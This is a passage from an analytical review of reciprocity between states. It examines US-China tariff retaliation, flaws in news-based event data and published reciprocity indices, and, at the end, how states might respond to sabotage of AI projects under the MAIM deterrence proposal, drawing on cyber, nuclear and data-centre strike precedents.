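China answered every time, always within the same month, so an equation with monthly lags, such as the one Yuan and colleagues used, would miss all eight answers. Some answers were this fast because China had prepared them. Both governments had published lists of the goods they would tax before the tariffs of July and September 2018 took effect, so China could respond the same day. This fits the view that states act on what they expect.

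Whether China matched the United States depends on the measure. In September 2018, China answered a US tariff on $200 billion of goods with a tariff on $60 billion, a ratio of 0.3. But the United States had sold China only about $130 billion of goods in 2017 and bought about $505 billion. As a share of imports from the other country, China's tariff covered slightly more, 46 per cent against 40 per cent. Measured by the duty each side would collect, the ratio was below 0.3, because China charged lower rates on some of the goods.

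In April 2025, China matched each US tariff increase exactly in percentage points. The US responses were less regular. The US added 50 points after China's 34-point increase, about 1.5 times as much, and 41 points after China's next increase of 50, about 0.8 times as much. China then announced that it would ignore further US increases because American goods could no longer sell in China at those rates. A response curve for tariffs would therefore flatten at the top even though the hostility had not eased.

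China also answered in other ways, partly because it had fewer imports to tax. On 2 December 2024 the United States tightened its export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. The next day, China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in electronics and weapons. In 2025 China twice combined tariffs with mineral controls. Counting only like-for-like answers would understate China's response, as it would the American responses in which Dixon found linkage.

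An exchange in the autumn of 2025 is harder to divide into initial moves and responses. On 29 September the US government extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already under restriction. Ten days later, China greatly widened its controls on rare earths. The next day, Trump threatened an additional 100 per cent tariff. China presented its controls as a matter of national security, while the US government treated them as an unprovoked escalation. On 30 October Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to a truce in which each side suspended its new controls for a year.

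Cooperation came through joint agreements. In Geneva in May 2025, both governments announced tariff cuts of 115 percentage points at the same time, and the October truce was also agreed jointly. Each side had raised barriers on its own, expecting an answer, but neither wanted to be the first to lower them. A lagged equation measures how one side responds to the other's earlier actions, so it detects no response when both act at once. This may be part of the reason why Yuan and colleagues found no answer to cooperation after 2001.

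Every row in the table begins with a US act, so the exchanges show more about how China responds than about how the United States does. They also all concern trade, where each side could hurt the other without risking war.

### An index of learning

El Ouardi (2025), in *The Economics of Strategic Learning in Trade Wars*, argues that Trump and Xi learned to answer each other more predictably between the first trade war and the second. The working paper was still under peer review at a journal when El Ouardi posted it. It compares Trump's first term with the period from 20 January to 15 August 2025, using data from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a Washington research institute.

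El Ouardi describes the data as 37,098 trade actions, but an "action" is usually one product on a list, so a single tariff decision that covers thousands of products counts thousands of times. No combination of rows in the paper's data summary adds up to 37,098. The main result, a correlation of 0.884 between the two countries' tariffs across 67 monthly observations, doesn't depend on that number.

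The paper reports this correlation both for the two sides' actions and for the share of trade under tariffs. The share is a poor guide to reciprocity because it rose on both sides during the trade war and seldom fell, and that common trend alone could produce a high correlation. A correlation also ignores how much larger one side's changes are than the other's. If both countries raised their tariff coverage once, in the same month, the correlation would be 1 even if one increase was 1 percentage point and the other was 80.

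The paper's Bilateral Learning Strength Index averages three scores, each between 0 and 1:

- **Symmetry:** (r + 1) ÷ 2, where r is the correlation between the two sides' tariff increases.
- **Lag consistency:** 1 − s ÷ 365, where s is the standard deviation of the response delays in days.
- **Stability:** the share of six-month windows in which the correlation is above 0.5.

El Ouardi interprets the index's rise from 0.735 to 0.890 as learning, but states can score high on the index without responding to each other. If two states' increases were unrelated, the symmetry score would still be 0.5, and if their delays varied by 30 days, the lag score would be 0.92. Even with a stability score of zero, these would give an index of 0.47, which the paper classes as "partial learning".

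The index also cannot detect the asymmetries that matter here. Swapping the two countries leaves the symmetry and stability scores unchanged, and the lag score doesn't separate Chinese delays from American ones. A state that always returned a tenth of its rival's increase would get a perfect symmetry score. The symmetry score uses only increases, so it can't show whether either side returned a concession.

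Some of the reported values are also inconsistent. The lag score of 0.823 for 2025 implies that delays had a standard deviation of about 65 days, but delays averaging 12 days, as the paper reports, could not have a standard deviation much above 50 in a period of only 207 days. The paper also reports a stability score of 0.955, but if the window moves forward a month at a time, the period contains at most three windows and the score could only be 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1.

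The two trade wars differed in speed. El Ouardi finds that US tariffs took 18 months to reach two-thirds of Chinese goods in the first war, but covered all of them almost at once in the second. Chinese tariffs covered about 63 per cent of US goods for two months before they also reached 100 per cent. Learning is one possible reason. Another is that in 2018 the US government relied on a trade law that required an investigation first, while in 2025 it used an emergency powers law that let the president act immediately. The paper assumes that the legal tools were the same in both wars.

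### Which differences recur

Which state appears to react more depends heavily on the data. Goldstein found that the United States tended to react more during the Cold War, while the GDELT results after 2001 suggest that China and Russia do. Both findings could be right for their periods, but uneven news coverage could also create such a difference. Suppose the United States and China each have a true response of 0.4, and the press reports every US act but only half of China's hostility and cooperation each month. With summed scores, China's response would appear to be 0.2 and the US response 0.8, a fourfold difference between states that respond identically. A source that missed half of the US acts instead would reverse the result.

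The effect of power is also uncertain. China's response to US hostility became easier to detect as China grew stronger, which fits the idea that weaker states are more cautious. But Russia's response also became easier to detect, and its economy had not caught up as China's had. In the trade war, the two sides' unequal positions most clearly affected the form of China's response. China sold the United States far more than it bought, so it had fewer imports to tax, and it restricted exports of minerals that American companies could not easily buy elsewhere.

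The most common finding is a difference between hostility and cooperation. It appears in Ward's study of the superpowers, Leng's work on crises and the GDELT work on US attitudes towards China, although these measure either how long hostility lasts or how strongly a state returns it. The trade exchanges suggest that the difference arises because a government can retaliate alone within a day, but usually wants to secure the other side's concession before making its own.

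## What news-based data can and cannot show

An equation fitted to event data relates reports about state A to reports about state B, and editors choose what to report. If a newspaper misses half of one state's acts, two equally responsive states can look very different. A sceptic could raise this objection to nearly every study of reciprocity. Editors' choices could also make the two series move together even if neither government paid attention to the other. Editors may run a minor protest only because it answers someone else's, send reporters to both capitals in a crisis, and lose interest in both when the crisis drags on. A researcher who has only the reports cannot easily separate the editors' behaviour from the governments'.

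The best reply to concerns about errors in news-based data is that an error can produce a particular finding only if it takes a particular form. Errors can hide a real response or make one appear where none occurred. A few studies use records that don't come from the press.

### Random errors

Suppose a program sometimes confuses a friendly act with a hostile one, and does so at random. If B's past behaviour is the only predictor in the equation, the estimated response shrinks towards zero:

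estimated b = true b × V ÷ (V + E)

If the variance of the errors is half the variance of B's true scores, a true response of 0.3 appears as 0.2. In this case, Goldstein was right that miscoding blurs real responses.

His argument is weaker once the equation includes inertia. Suppose A and B never respond to each other, each has an inertia of 0.7, and outside events such as a regional war move both, so their scores correlate at 0.6. With perfect records, the equation would correctly give a response of zero. With random errors of the same relative size in both series, it gives an inertia of about 0.42 and a response of about 0.11. This false response appears because A's recorded score is now a poor measure of A's actual behavior, and B's score supplies some of the missing information. It is about as large as the 0.1 in the earlier illustration of weak reciprocity between great powers.

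Researchers can correct for such errors if people check a sample of the coding to find out how often the program is wrong. But the people checking may also make mistakes. Schrodt and Yonamine report that programs have matched people's accuracy in several published tests, although the people were quite inaccurate in some of them.

### Joint events entered twice

Other errors come from the coding rules. A meeting has two participants, but an event record has one source and one target, so coders usually enter the meeting once in each direction. *04*, the CAMEO rules for consultations published by Schrodt's consultancy, Parus Analytics, applies the same practice to telephone calls and negotiations. Coders record a visit as "make a visit" for the guest and "host a visit" for the host. Talks between two officials in a third country therefore produce six events, two for the meeting and two for each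 official's visit. Parus Analytics' *06*, on cooperation, codes a signed treaty as two events with the actors reversed.

In one example, Saddam Hussein arrives in Amman and goes straight into talks with King Hussein of Jordan. The table uses Parus Analytics' weights for these codes.

| Part of the trip | Iraq to Jordan | Jordan to Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| The visit | +1.9 | +2.8 |
| The talks | +7.0 | +7.0 |
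| Total | +8.9 | +9.8 |

Jordan appears to have returned slightly more friendliness than it received, although the two leaders took part in the same meeting. A signed agreement would add another 8 points in each direction.

Double entry alone doesn't create a delayed response, since both entries have the same date, but that date can be wrong. *Introducing ICBe* (Douglass, Scherer and colleagues, 2024) classifies ICEWS and two similar collections, Phoenix and Terrier, as dating events by the article's date rather than the act's. If a program takes the Iraqi visit from Monday's story and the Jordanian side of the talks from Tuesday's, one meeting looks like an overture and a reply.

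The supplement to *Detecting reciprocity at a global scale* hints that joint events matter. Frank and colleagues found stronger mutual influence in pairs with a larger share of verbal cooperation, the class that includes meetings and calls. The reported correlation was 0.184, but the published p-value of .002 would fit a correlation nearer 0.28, so one of the two is probably a misprint. Pairs with a larger share of material cooperation had weaker mutual influence, so general friendliness does not obviously explain the result.

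None of the checks in the supplement removes joint events. The test of uneven reporting deletes acts at random, so it doesn't simulate editors who report an act mainly when it draws a reply.

### A weighted reciprocity of 0.934

Jian, Cao and Ward (2026), in *Dynamic Latent Space Modeling of Inhomogeneous Poisson Network Processes*, give a figure that looks like overwhelming evidence of reciprocity. They studied about 4.3 million cooperative ICEWS events among 60 major economies from 1995 to 2022. For each pair, they took the difference between the number of events in one direction and the number in the other, then calculated:

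weighted reciprocity = 1 − (sum of the differences ÷ total number of events)

The result is 1 if every pair's totals are equal in both directions and 0 if each pair's events all go one way. Jian and colleagues obtained 0.934.

Double entry raises this number, because a joint event adds one to each side's count without changing the difference between them. If joint events make up a share s of the total, and r is the weighted reciprocity of the remaining events, the overall figure is s + (1 − s)·r. Jian and colleagues don't report s, but r can be calculated from this formula for any assumed value of s.

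| Assumed share of joint events | Weighted reciprocity of the rest |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.93 |
| 50% | 0.87 |
| 75% | 0.74 |
| 90% | 0.34 |

Double entry could explain a large part of the figure but is unlikely to explain all of it. That would require about 93 per cent of the events to be joint, and the cooperative categories also include public statements, appeals, praise and aid, which usually have a single source.

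Even if no event were joint, a score of 0.934 would not show that states respond to each other. The average pair has about 2,400 events. If a coin toss decided the direction of each one, the two totals would typically differ by about 39, and the pair would score 0.98. The index also ignores time, so shuffling the dates of all the events across the 28 years would leave the score at exactly 0.934. A state that promptly returned half of its partner's friendly acts, however, would score only 0.67.

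Jian and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.987 between the logarithms of the event counts in the two directions. Much of this must come from differences between pairs of countries, since the United States and China generate far more news in either direction than Sweden and Bangladesh. They use both figures only to justify a model that ignores direction, and they warn that the number of events reflects media attention as well as politics.

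### One conflict in four data sets

If news-based data recorded relations between states accurately, different databases would show roughly the same changes. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* tests this by comparing its own database with three machine-coded ones, using wars, sanctions, alliances and other changes that independent sources document.

| | Study's own | ICEWS | Phoenix | GDELT |
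|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documented changes matched by an event in the expected direction | 91.7% | 86.9% | 79.4% | 97.2% |
| Average number of events for a pair in a year with a documented change | 3 | 372 | 61 | 4,083 |
| Difference in annual score with documented conflict | −1.467 | −0.475 | −0.295 | −0.120 |
| Difference in annual score with documented cooperation | +0.475 | +0.194 | −0.133 | +0.033 |

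GDELT has the best match rate, partly because a collection with thousands of events for a pair will nearly always contain a hostile one. Yet its annual score changes least in years of conflict. If a pair has two routine events worth +2 each and then a military attack worth −10, the average falls from +2 to −2. With 4,000 routine events instead of two, the same attack lowers the average by only 0.003.

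Adding up the scores doesn't solve the problem, because the attack would subtract 10 points but a 1 per cent increase in routine news would add 80. Researchers studying how states answer attacks have to separate the attacks from routine events before calculating any score.

In GDELT and Phoenix, the differences for documented cooperation are too small to distinguish from zero. This weakens Yuan and colleagues' GDELT-based finding that neither the United States nor China answered the other's cooperation after 2001. Their monthly scores differ from annual averages, but the lack of response they found could be a fault of the data.

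The study's own database is meant to contain only events that mattered to a relationship, so its scores are bound to change more when something important happens. Those larger changes are not necessarily more accurate.

### Coding by language models

Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model with access to web search, compiled that database. For each pair of countries and each year, it searched for significant events, assigned each a CAMEO code and scored it on the Goldstein scale. The database contains 373,020 events from 1960 to 2024, each involving at least one of 24 major nations.

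A language model can use context that older programs ignored. One model scored US military aid to Ukraine in 2022 as a hostile act towards Russia, at −8.0. ICEWS scores, by contrast, are deliberately neutral. Lautenschlager explains in *ICEWS Events and Aggregations* that a military agreement between China and North Korea counts as cooperation, even though the United States would consider it hostile.

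To check the model, six research assistants from Peking University compiled their own records for 200 cases, each covering one pair of states in one year, without seeing the model's records. Their annual scores correlated at 0.80 with the model's, compared with 0.76 between two assistants. When an assistant and the model had both recorded an event, their scores for it correlated at 0.92, so the differences came mainly from which events were included. The audit found three fabricated events among the model's 856.

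Four language models also agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.88, but they may share the same mistakes. Overos, Hlatky and colleagues (2024), in *Coding with the machines*, caution that the reliability of such models varies greatly with the prompt, the subject and the task, so good results in one project do not guarantee good results in the next.

For research on reciprocity, the choice of events is a bigger worry than the scores. The model and the assistants both worked with hindsight, so a border clash that provoked a famous reply was more likely to seem significant to them than one the other side ignored. That would make states look more responsive than they were. *Measuring Geopolitical Alignment and Economic Growth* checks for hindsight by using only formal acts, but it does so for its analysis of economic growth, not for reciprocity.

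The list for the United States and Russia in 2022 contains five hostile American acts and a prisoner exchange. It contains no hostile Russian acts towards the United States, although Russia barred Joe Biden from entering the country that March. Someone using the list to test for reciprocity would conclude that Russia had not retaliated for any of the American acts. The database works better for its intended purpose, measuring how friendly a relationship was in a given year, because that doesn't require an equally complete record of both sides.

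### Uneven and repeated reports

Coverage has also grown. Counting each pair of states once per year, 32 per cent have at least one event in the same database in the 1950s, compared with 80 per cent in the 2020s. Statistical tests detect more responses in a fuller record, so better coverage could make states seem to have become more responsive.

Comparing news sources gives some idea of what they miss. *The Prevalence and Severity of Underreporting Bias in Machine- and Human-Coded Data* (2018) evaluates a method of this kind for reports of state repression. In a simple version, one agency reports 60 acts, another reports 50, and 30 appear in both. The second agency caught half of the first one's acts, so its 50 are probably about half of the true total. That puts the total at about 100, including about 20 acts that neither agency reported. This only works if the agencies miss acts independently.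 If neither has a reporter in the country, the estimate will be too low.

Comparing newspapers from different countries would be a tougher test of national bias. Baggott's *Testing the Security Dilemma in US-China Relations, 1949-2011* uses one set of events from the *New York Times* and another from the *People's Daily*. If both sets showed China answering American hostility, the habits of American editors could hardly explain the pattern.

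Repeated reports can distort the apparent size of an act. ICEWS scores do not account for size, but Lautenschlager notes that larger acts attract more stories and so produce more events. Repetition is therefore a rough measure of size, but it also reflects press interest. If A's raid appears in 40 reports and B's equally severe reply in 10, summed scores make the reply look a quarter as large as the raid. Follow-up stories can also spread one raid over several days, which a researcher may mistake for inertia.

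Schrodt lists media fatigue among the main influences on event data. As reporters lose interest in a conflict, they file fewer stories about both sides, and the fall in recorded hostility can look like mutual restraint. He also notes that the ICEWS coding covered only the first four sentences of each story, so it would miss a reply mentioned further down.

### Secret, denied and late-revealed acts

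Better coding cannot recover an act that no journalist knew about. On 6 September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building in eastern Syria that US officials later identified as a nuclear reactor. Syria at first said only that Israeli planes had entered its airspace and dropped munitions on empty land. Israel did not officially acknowledge the strike until March 2018. A program that dates events by an article's publication date could record an airspace violation in 2007 and an air strike in 2018.

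Secrecy affects estimates of reciprocity differently depending on which act is hidden.

| Attack | Answer | What a researcher sees |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Public | An answer in kind |
| Public | Secret | An attack that drew no response |
| Secret | Public | Unprovoked hostility by the victim |
| Secret | Secret | Nothing |

If a state answers every public attack but does so secretly half the time, the data will suggest that it tolerates half of them.

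Histories written later can fill some of the gaps. Douglass and colleagues had people code 471 narratives of international crises from 1918 to 2017, sentence by sentence. The coders dated each event by when the act took place, and they could also record when a government discovered something, which helps establish whether that government was responding to a secret act. But the narratives cover only crises, so they leave out covert attacks that never led to one.

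### Findings that withstand these problems

The most secure findings come from records that don't depend on which events the press chose to report. Governments publish tariff orders, so there is little doubt that China answered American tariffs within days. In Gaza, United Nations staff logged attacks as they happened, including rockets that hurt nobody. Those records still leave room for dispute about the size of each side's response.

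In news-based data, the evidence that states reciprocate hostility is more reliable than the evidence that they reciprocate cooperation. A sanction or a denunciation normally comes from one state, whereas much recorded cooperation consists of meetings and agreements that coders enter twice, once in each direction. Clashes are an exception, since a report that two armies exchanged fire may also produce an event in each direction. Minhas and colleagues found reciprocity in conflict across 50 countries. Double entry of meetings can't explain that result, although press attention may have inflated it.

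Exact quantities are much less reliable. Using a different source or score could change the number of reciprocating pairs, the strength of inertia, or which of two states appears to react more.

Shared press attention, hindsight and double entry all tend to make two states' scores move together. These errors are therefore unlikely to have produced the inverse response found in Bosnia, though that finding may have other weaknesses. They could, however, hide a real tendency to yield to force, so the fact that most studies don't find one is weaker evidence against it than it first appears.

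## What the evidence implies for responses to attacks on AI projects

Researchers have begun to ask how a state would respond if a rival attacked its artificial intelligence (AI) projects. Much of the discussion starts from *Superintelligence Strategy*, which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published in March 2025. They expect that if a state came close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks, other great powers would threaten to sabotage the project. The sabotage could range from covert interference to physical attacks on data centres. Since each power could do this to the others, they expect that none would dare to race ahead. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back from attacking because each could destroy the other in return.

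### What the proposal requires of the victim

Under mutual assured destruction, the fear of retaliation deters the first attack. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* points out that MAIM is not based on a threat of retaliation. A state threatens to stop its rival's project, and any retaliation would come afterwards from the rival. MAIM therefore depends on the rival giving way to threats of sabotage and slowing down. If sabotage happens anyway, MAIM also depends on the rival keeping its response small enough to avoid a war.

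Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments could help with the response by explaining in advance how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied to critics that capable states would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that stabilising measures could turn this impulse into deterrence.

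The expected response also affects whether a state would carry out its threat. In simplified terms, a state gains from sabotage when:

s·p·L > R

Here p is the chance that, without sabotage, the rival's project gives it a decisive advantage, L is the loss this would cause, s is the chance that sabotage prevents it, and R is the harm the victim's response does to the attacker. With invented values of 0.2 for p, 100 for L and 0.5 for s, the expected loss that sabotage prevents, p × s × L, is 10. The state therefore attacks if it expects R to be 8, but not if it expects R to be 12. Threats of sabotage are believable when everyone expects a weak response, but a state may then also attack on a false alarm. A government that is racing ahead has little reason to believe the threats if everyone expects a strong response.

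Critics doubt that such a balance would hold. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that MAIM has no stable equilibrium and that its uncertainty would make miscalculation more likely. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability would require each side to see enough of the other's projects and be able to sabotage them. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if AI projects become very resistant to covert and cyber sabotage, only the threat of missile attacks would remain, and the situation would be "dangerously unstable". Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, contrasts the proposal with more cautious views of how much AI will change deterrence.

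*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares MAIM with a 2023 proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's co-founder. He called for an international moratorium on frontier AI whose members would be willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. Such a threat would be closer to NATO's ultimatum in Bosnia than to threats between equal rivals, for whom the evidence that pressure works is weaker.

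### How such an attack differs from the acts in the data

Most recorded acts between great powers are talk and diplomacy, which governments usually want others to notice. Covert sabotage of an AI project might look like an ordinary technical fault. A victim that doesn't realise it was attacked cannot retaliate, and one that does may keep quiet to avoid embarrassment or protect its sources. News-based data therefore tend to miss this kind of attack, whereas a missile strike on a data centre would be obvious at once and reporters would cover it for weeks.

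The target of a protest or a sanction also knows from the start who is responsible, but the victim of covert sabotage has to work it out. A leading AI developer may have several enemies with the means and a motive.

An attack on an AI project would also be unusually severe. On Goldstein's scale, a criticism scores −2.2 and a destructive act that injures nobody scores −8.3. Even −8.3 could be far too mild if the victim believed that the project would decide its future security. The thresholds and spirals described earlier are further reasons not to predict the response to such an attack from responses to protests and meetings.

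Great powers have denounced each other thousands of times and know roughly what to expect in return. They have no such experience with attacks on AI projects. The closest evidence comes from cyber operations, attacks on nuclear programmes and, since March 2026, strikes on commercial data centres.

### How states answer cyber operations

Kostyuk and Zhukov (2019), in *Invisible Digital Front*, examined whether cyber attacks changed the fighting in eastern Ukraine. They collected records of 1,841 cyber attacks from August 2013 to February 2016, most of them low-level acts such as flooding a website with traffic. They also collected records of 26,289 acts of physical violence in the Donbas region. To reduce false reports, they kept only events that appeared in more than one source. They then fitted a daily VAR to four series from May 2014 to February 2015, covering each side's cyber attacks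 and each side's physical violence.

Government and rebel forces answered each other's physical violence. Rebel attacks rose immediately after government operations, while government operations peaked about two days after rebel attacks. After 30 days, rebel attacks accounted for 7 per cent of the variation in government violence, and government operations for 12 per cent of the variation in rebel violence. Cyber attacks never accounted for more than about 2 per cent of the variation in either side's violence. Neither side's hackers responded detectably to the other's, and data from Syria's civil war gave similar results.

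However, an equation fitted to daily data can miss slow responses. The leader of the most active pro-Ukrainian hacking group told Kostyuk and Zhukov that he had founded it in March 2014 in response to Russian cyber attacks. By his account the group was answering in kind, but its operations became visible only in May, after new volunteers had joined. Many of the hackers were also volunteers with little government support, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how a government would respond to sabotage of a national project.

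Studies of rival states come closer to that case. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense*, Valeriano and Jensen (2019) counted how many of 272 cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016 drew a retaliatory cyber operation within a year. "Degradation" in the table means an attempt to damage or destroy part of the target's networks or operations, so it is the type most like sabotage.

| Type of operation | Number | Drew a cyber response | Share |
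|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage | 148 | 41 | 28% |
| Disruption | 89 | 30 | 34% |
| Degradation | 35 | 17 | 49% |
| All | 272 | 88 | 32% |

Valeriano and Jensen's text gives a total of 89, but their tables add up to 88. States were more likely to respond to degradation operations than to the other types. If the operations were independent of one another, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 3 per cent of the time. Even so, about half of the degradation operations drew no known cyber response.

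Valeriano and Jensen also scored each operation and response for severity from 0 to 10, where 7 and above means lasting national damage or deaths. No response scored above 6. They write that responses tended to match the original attack and were rarely more severe, but in their appendix 30 of the 88 responses were harsher than the original attack, 39 matched it and 19 were milder. Nearly all the harsher responses followed mild attacks. Only one of the 28 responses to attacks scoring 4 or more was harsher, and the six responses to the 15 most severe attacks were all milder.

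This fits the view that states avoid escalating once an exchange becomes dangerous. But part of the pattern would appear even if they didn't, because severe operations are rare and most responses will be milder than an extreme attack. Fifteen cases are also too few to show how states usually answer severe sabotage.

The overall rate of retaliation is probably higher than this response rate, because Valeriano and Jensen did not count economic sanctions or criminal charges as cyber responses, and states may have retaliated secretly. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable on earlier work with such data, the political scientist Jon Lindsay noted that the evidence of restraint concerns publicly reported operations, and he criticised the restriction to pairs of rivals. Maness, Valeriano and colleagues (2023) have since expanded the dataset to 429 incidents, but it still covers only rivals.

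Only 11 of the 272 cyber operations, or 4 per cent, produced even a temporary concession, and in each case the attacker also used other pressure, such as sanctions or military threats. Sabotage can delay a project without producing a concession, but these figures give little support to the idea that a government would abandon a project it considered vital because a rival had damaged it once.

*The Impact of Cyber Conflict on International Interactions* uses weekly event data to track relations between states after cyber operations. Denial of service was the only method that affected how hostile or cooperative the states were, and changing the other side's behaviour was the only aim that did. A denial-of-service attack overwhelms a website or network until users cannot reach it, which usually does little lasting damage but is hard to hide. How public an attack is may therefore affect relations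 more than the harm it does, at least in data drawn from the news.

Researchers disagree about whether this restraint will last. *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) describes optimists who stress that states have not answered cyber attacks with armed force. Pessimists reply that attacks on hospitals, power grids and elections are bringing states closer to a lethal attack. In May 2019 Israel did bomb a building in Gaza that it said Hamas used for cyber operations, but the two sides were already exchanging fire. Valeriano also finds in *Cyber Spillover* that states mostly avoid turning a cyber dispute into a physical one. If so, a state would have more reason to fear retaliation after bombing a data centre than after interfering with its computers.

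### What followed attacks on nuclear programmes

An important similarity between nuclear programmes and advanced AI projects is that a rival may attack them for what they could make possible later. The table gives the first clear response to each of six attacks.

| Attack | First clear response | Delay | Size and kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel destroys Iraq's Osirak reactor, June 1981 | Complaint to the United Nations | Days | Diplomatic, with no military reply |
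| Stuxnet computer worm damages Iranian centrifuges, discovered June 2010 | Cyber attacks on US banks | About 18 months | Temporary disruption |
| Explosion at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant, April 2021 | Iran announces enrichment to 60 per cent | 2 days | Expansion of the programme |
| Israel attacks Iranian nuclear and military sites, 13 June 2025 | Drones, then ballistic missiles | Hours | Hundreds of missiles over 12 days |
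| United States bombs three Iranian nuclear sites, 22 June 2025 | Missiles at a US base in Qatar | 1 day | 14 missiles, with no deaths |
| United States and Israel begin a wider war on Iran, February 2026 | Missiles and drones at Israel and Gulf states | Within a day | Thousands of missiles and drones |

Iraq was already at war with Iran in 1981 and could hardly have fought Israel as well. It turned to the United Nations, where on 19 June the Security Council condemned the attack. Iraq also moved its weapons work into secret facilities and expanded it, as UN inspectors discovered after the 1991 Gulf War. Whether the attack caused this expansion is uncertain, because Iraq might have sought a bomb anyway. Iraq fired about 40 missiles at Israel during the 1991 war, but it was then trying to split the coalition against it, so the missiles are hard to count as a response to an air raid ten years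 earlier.

The response to Stuxnet is even harder to identify. Journalists and researchers widely attribute the worm to the United States and Israel, but neither government has officially acknowledged it. In December 2011, hackers whom US prosecutors later linked to the Iranian government began attacking the websites of American banks. A leaked US intelligence document from 2013 called such attacks retaliation for Western activity against Iran's nuclear programme. But the United States was also tightening sanctions on Iran in those years, so the hackers may have been responding to the sanctions as well.

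After the explosion at Natanz, which Iran blamed on Israel, the Iranian government responded by announcing that it would enrich uranium to 60 per cent purity, much closer to the level needed for weapons. If a government similarly responded to sabotage of an AI project by putting more money and people into the project, the attack could speed up the race it was meant to slow.

Iran responded very differently to the two attacks of June 2025. Israel bombed nuclear sites and killed senior commanders and scientists, and Iran fired at Israeli cities for 12 days. After the American strikes, Iran gave warning before it attacked the US base in Qatar. Its government said it had used as many missiles as the United States had used bombs, which is unusually close to a deliberate tit for tat. A ceasefire followed the next day. But Iran was much weaker than the United States and already under heavy Israeli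 attack, so its restraint may be weak evidence of how an equal would respond.

By 2026 that restraint was gone. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reports that Iran hit targets in the Gulf the day after the first US and Israeli strikes. Iran aimed more than 2,800 drones and missiles at the United Arab Emirates (UAE), far more than at Israel. In mid-September, *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) described the war as showing no sign of easing. A government that had expected another limited response based on June 2025 would have been badly wrong.

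These cases also leave out attacks that governments considered and rejected. American officials discussed a strike on China's nuclear facilities before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials raised the possibility of one in 1969, but neither government attacked. In every case in the table, the victim was weaker than at least one of its attackers and had no nuclear weapons. If attackers avoid victims that could retaliate strongly, these cases will understate how strongly a great power would retaliate.

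### Strikes on data centres

The nearest precedent for an attack on an AI project comes from Iran's retaliation in 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones damaged three data centres run by Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) reports AWS's confirmation that drones directly struck two sites in the UAE and that another landed near a third site, in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* cites the Uptime Institute, a data centre standards body, which called it the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale (very large) cloud provider. Several UAE banks reported disruption.

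Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed that they had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS ran computing work for the US military there. AWS would not comment. In July, the Guards said they had hit Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). In September, Markovic's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (2026) reported that customers in both countries had permanently lost data. Hindustan Times reported that the sites were still offline.

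The strikes do not show how a state responds to an attack on an AI project. They hit cloud facilities smaller than the data centres that developers build for AI. They also came in the middle of a war, so any American or Emirati response cannot be separated from the rest of the fighting.

Iran's response to attacks on its territory is evidence of where retaliation may fall. It struck an American company's property in two other countries. A government that sabotaged a rival's AI project could likewise face retaliation against its companies abroad or the allies that host them.

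### Blaming the wrong state

Uncertainty about the attacker spreads the response in another way. Suppose, as an invented example, that a victim answers sabotage with 4 units of hostility and has a 70 per cent chance of naming the right attacker. If it always retaliates against someone, the expected response is:

- **Towards the attacker:** 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 units
- **Towards an innocent state:** 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units

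These are averages. In any single case, the victim directs all 4 units at one state, and three times in ten that state is innocent. If the innocent state returns 0.4 of the hostility it receives, it sends back 1.6 units. The victim, believing that it has punished the culprit, may see this as a second attack and retaliate again, which could start a conflict between two states even though neither carried out the original attack.

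Misattribution also lowers the expected penalty for sabotage. In the earlier example, the attacker gained 10 from sabotage, and a response that inflicted a loss of 12 was enough to deter it. With a 70 per cent chance of suffering that response, the attacker's expected loss falls to 8.4, which is less than its gain. The victim would need to identify the attacker correctly more than 83 per cent of the time to restore deterrence.

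The targeted state could wait for better evidence. If an investigation raised its chance of identifying the attacker correctly to 90 per cent, the expected response towards an innocent state would fall from 1.2 units to 0.4. But if the investigation took a year, other disputes would have arisen in the meantime, and the attacker might not recognise the response as an answer to the sabotage.

### Predictions for an attack by one great power on another

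Evidence from several kinds of conflict supports some predictions, while others depend on a few cases involving much weaker states. The ratings below are judgements because no equation in this literature gives a probability for an attack of this kind.

| Prediction | Main evidence | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| The victim will answer an open, severe attack with some form of hostility | Cold War and Middle East studies; Iran in 2025 and 2026; Chinese answers to US tariffs | High |
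| Its first response to an open attack will come within days | Iran in 2025 and 2026; Gaza; tariffs | Moderate, since a military reply may never come, as in Iraq in 1981 |
| Covert sabotage will often draw no public response for months | About half of damaging cyber operations drew no known cyber response within a year; Stuxnet | Moderate, since secret responses are missing from the data |
| The response will fall partly on other targets or in other areas of policy | Cyber attacks on US banks; strikes on Gulf states; Chinese mineral controls | Moderate |
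| The victim will continue its project, perhaps faster or in secret | Iraq after 1981; Iran in 2021 | Low to moderate, since there are few cases and all are nuclear |
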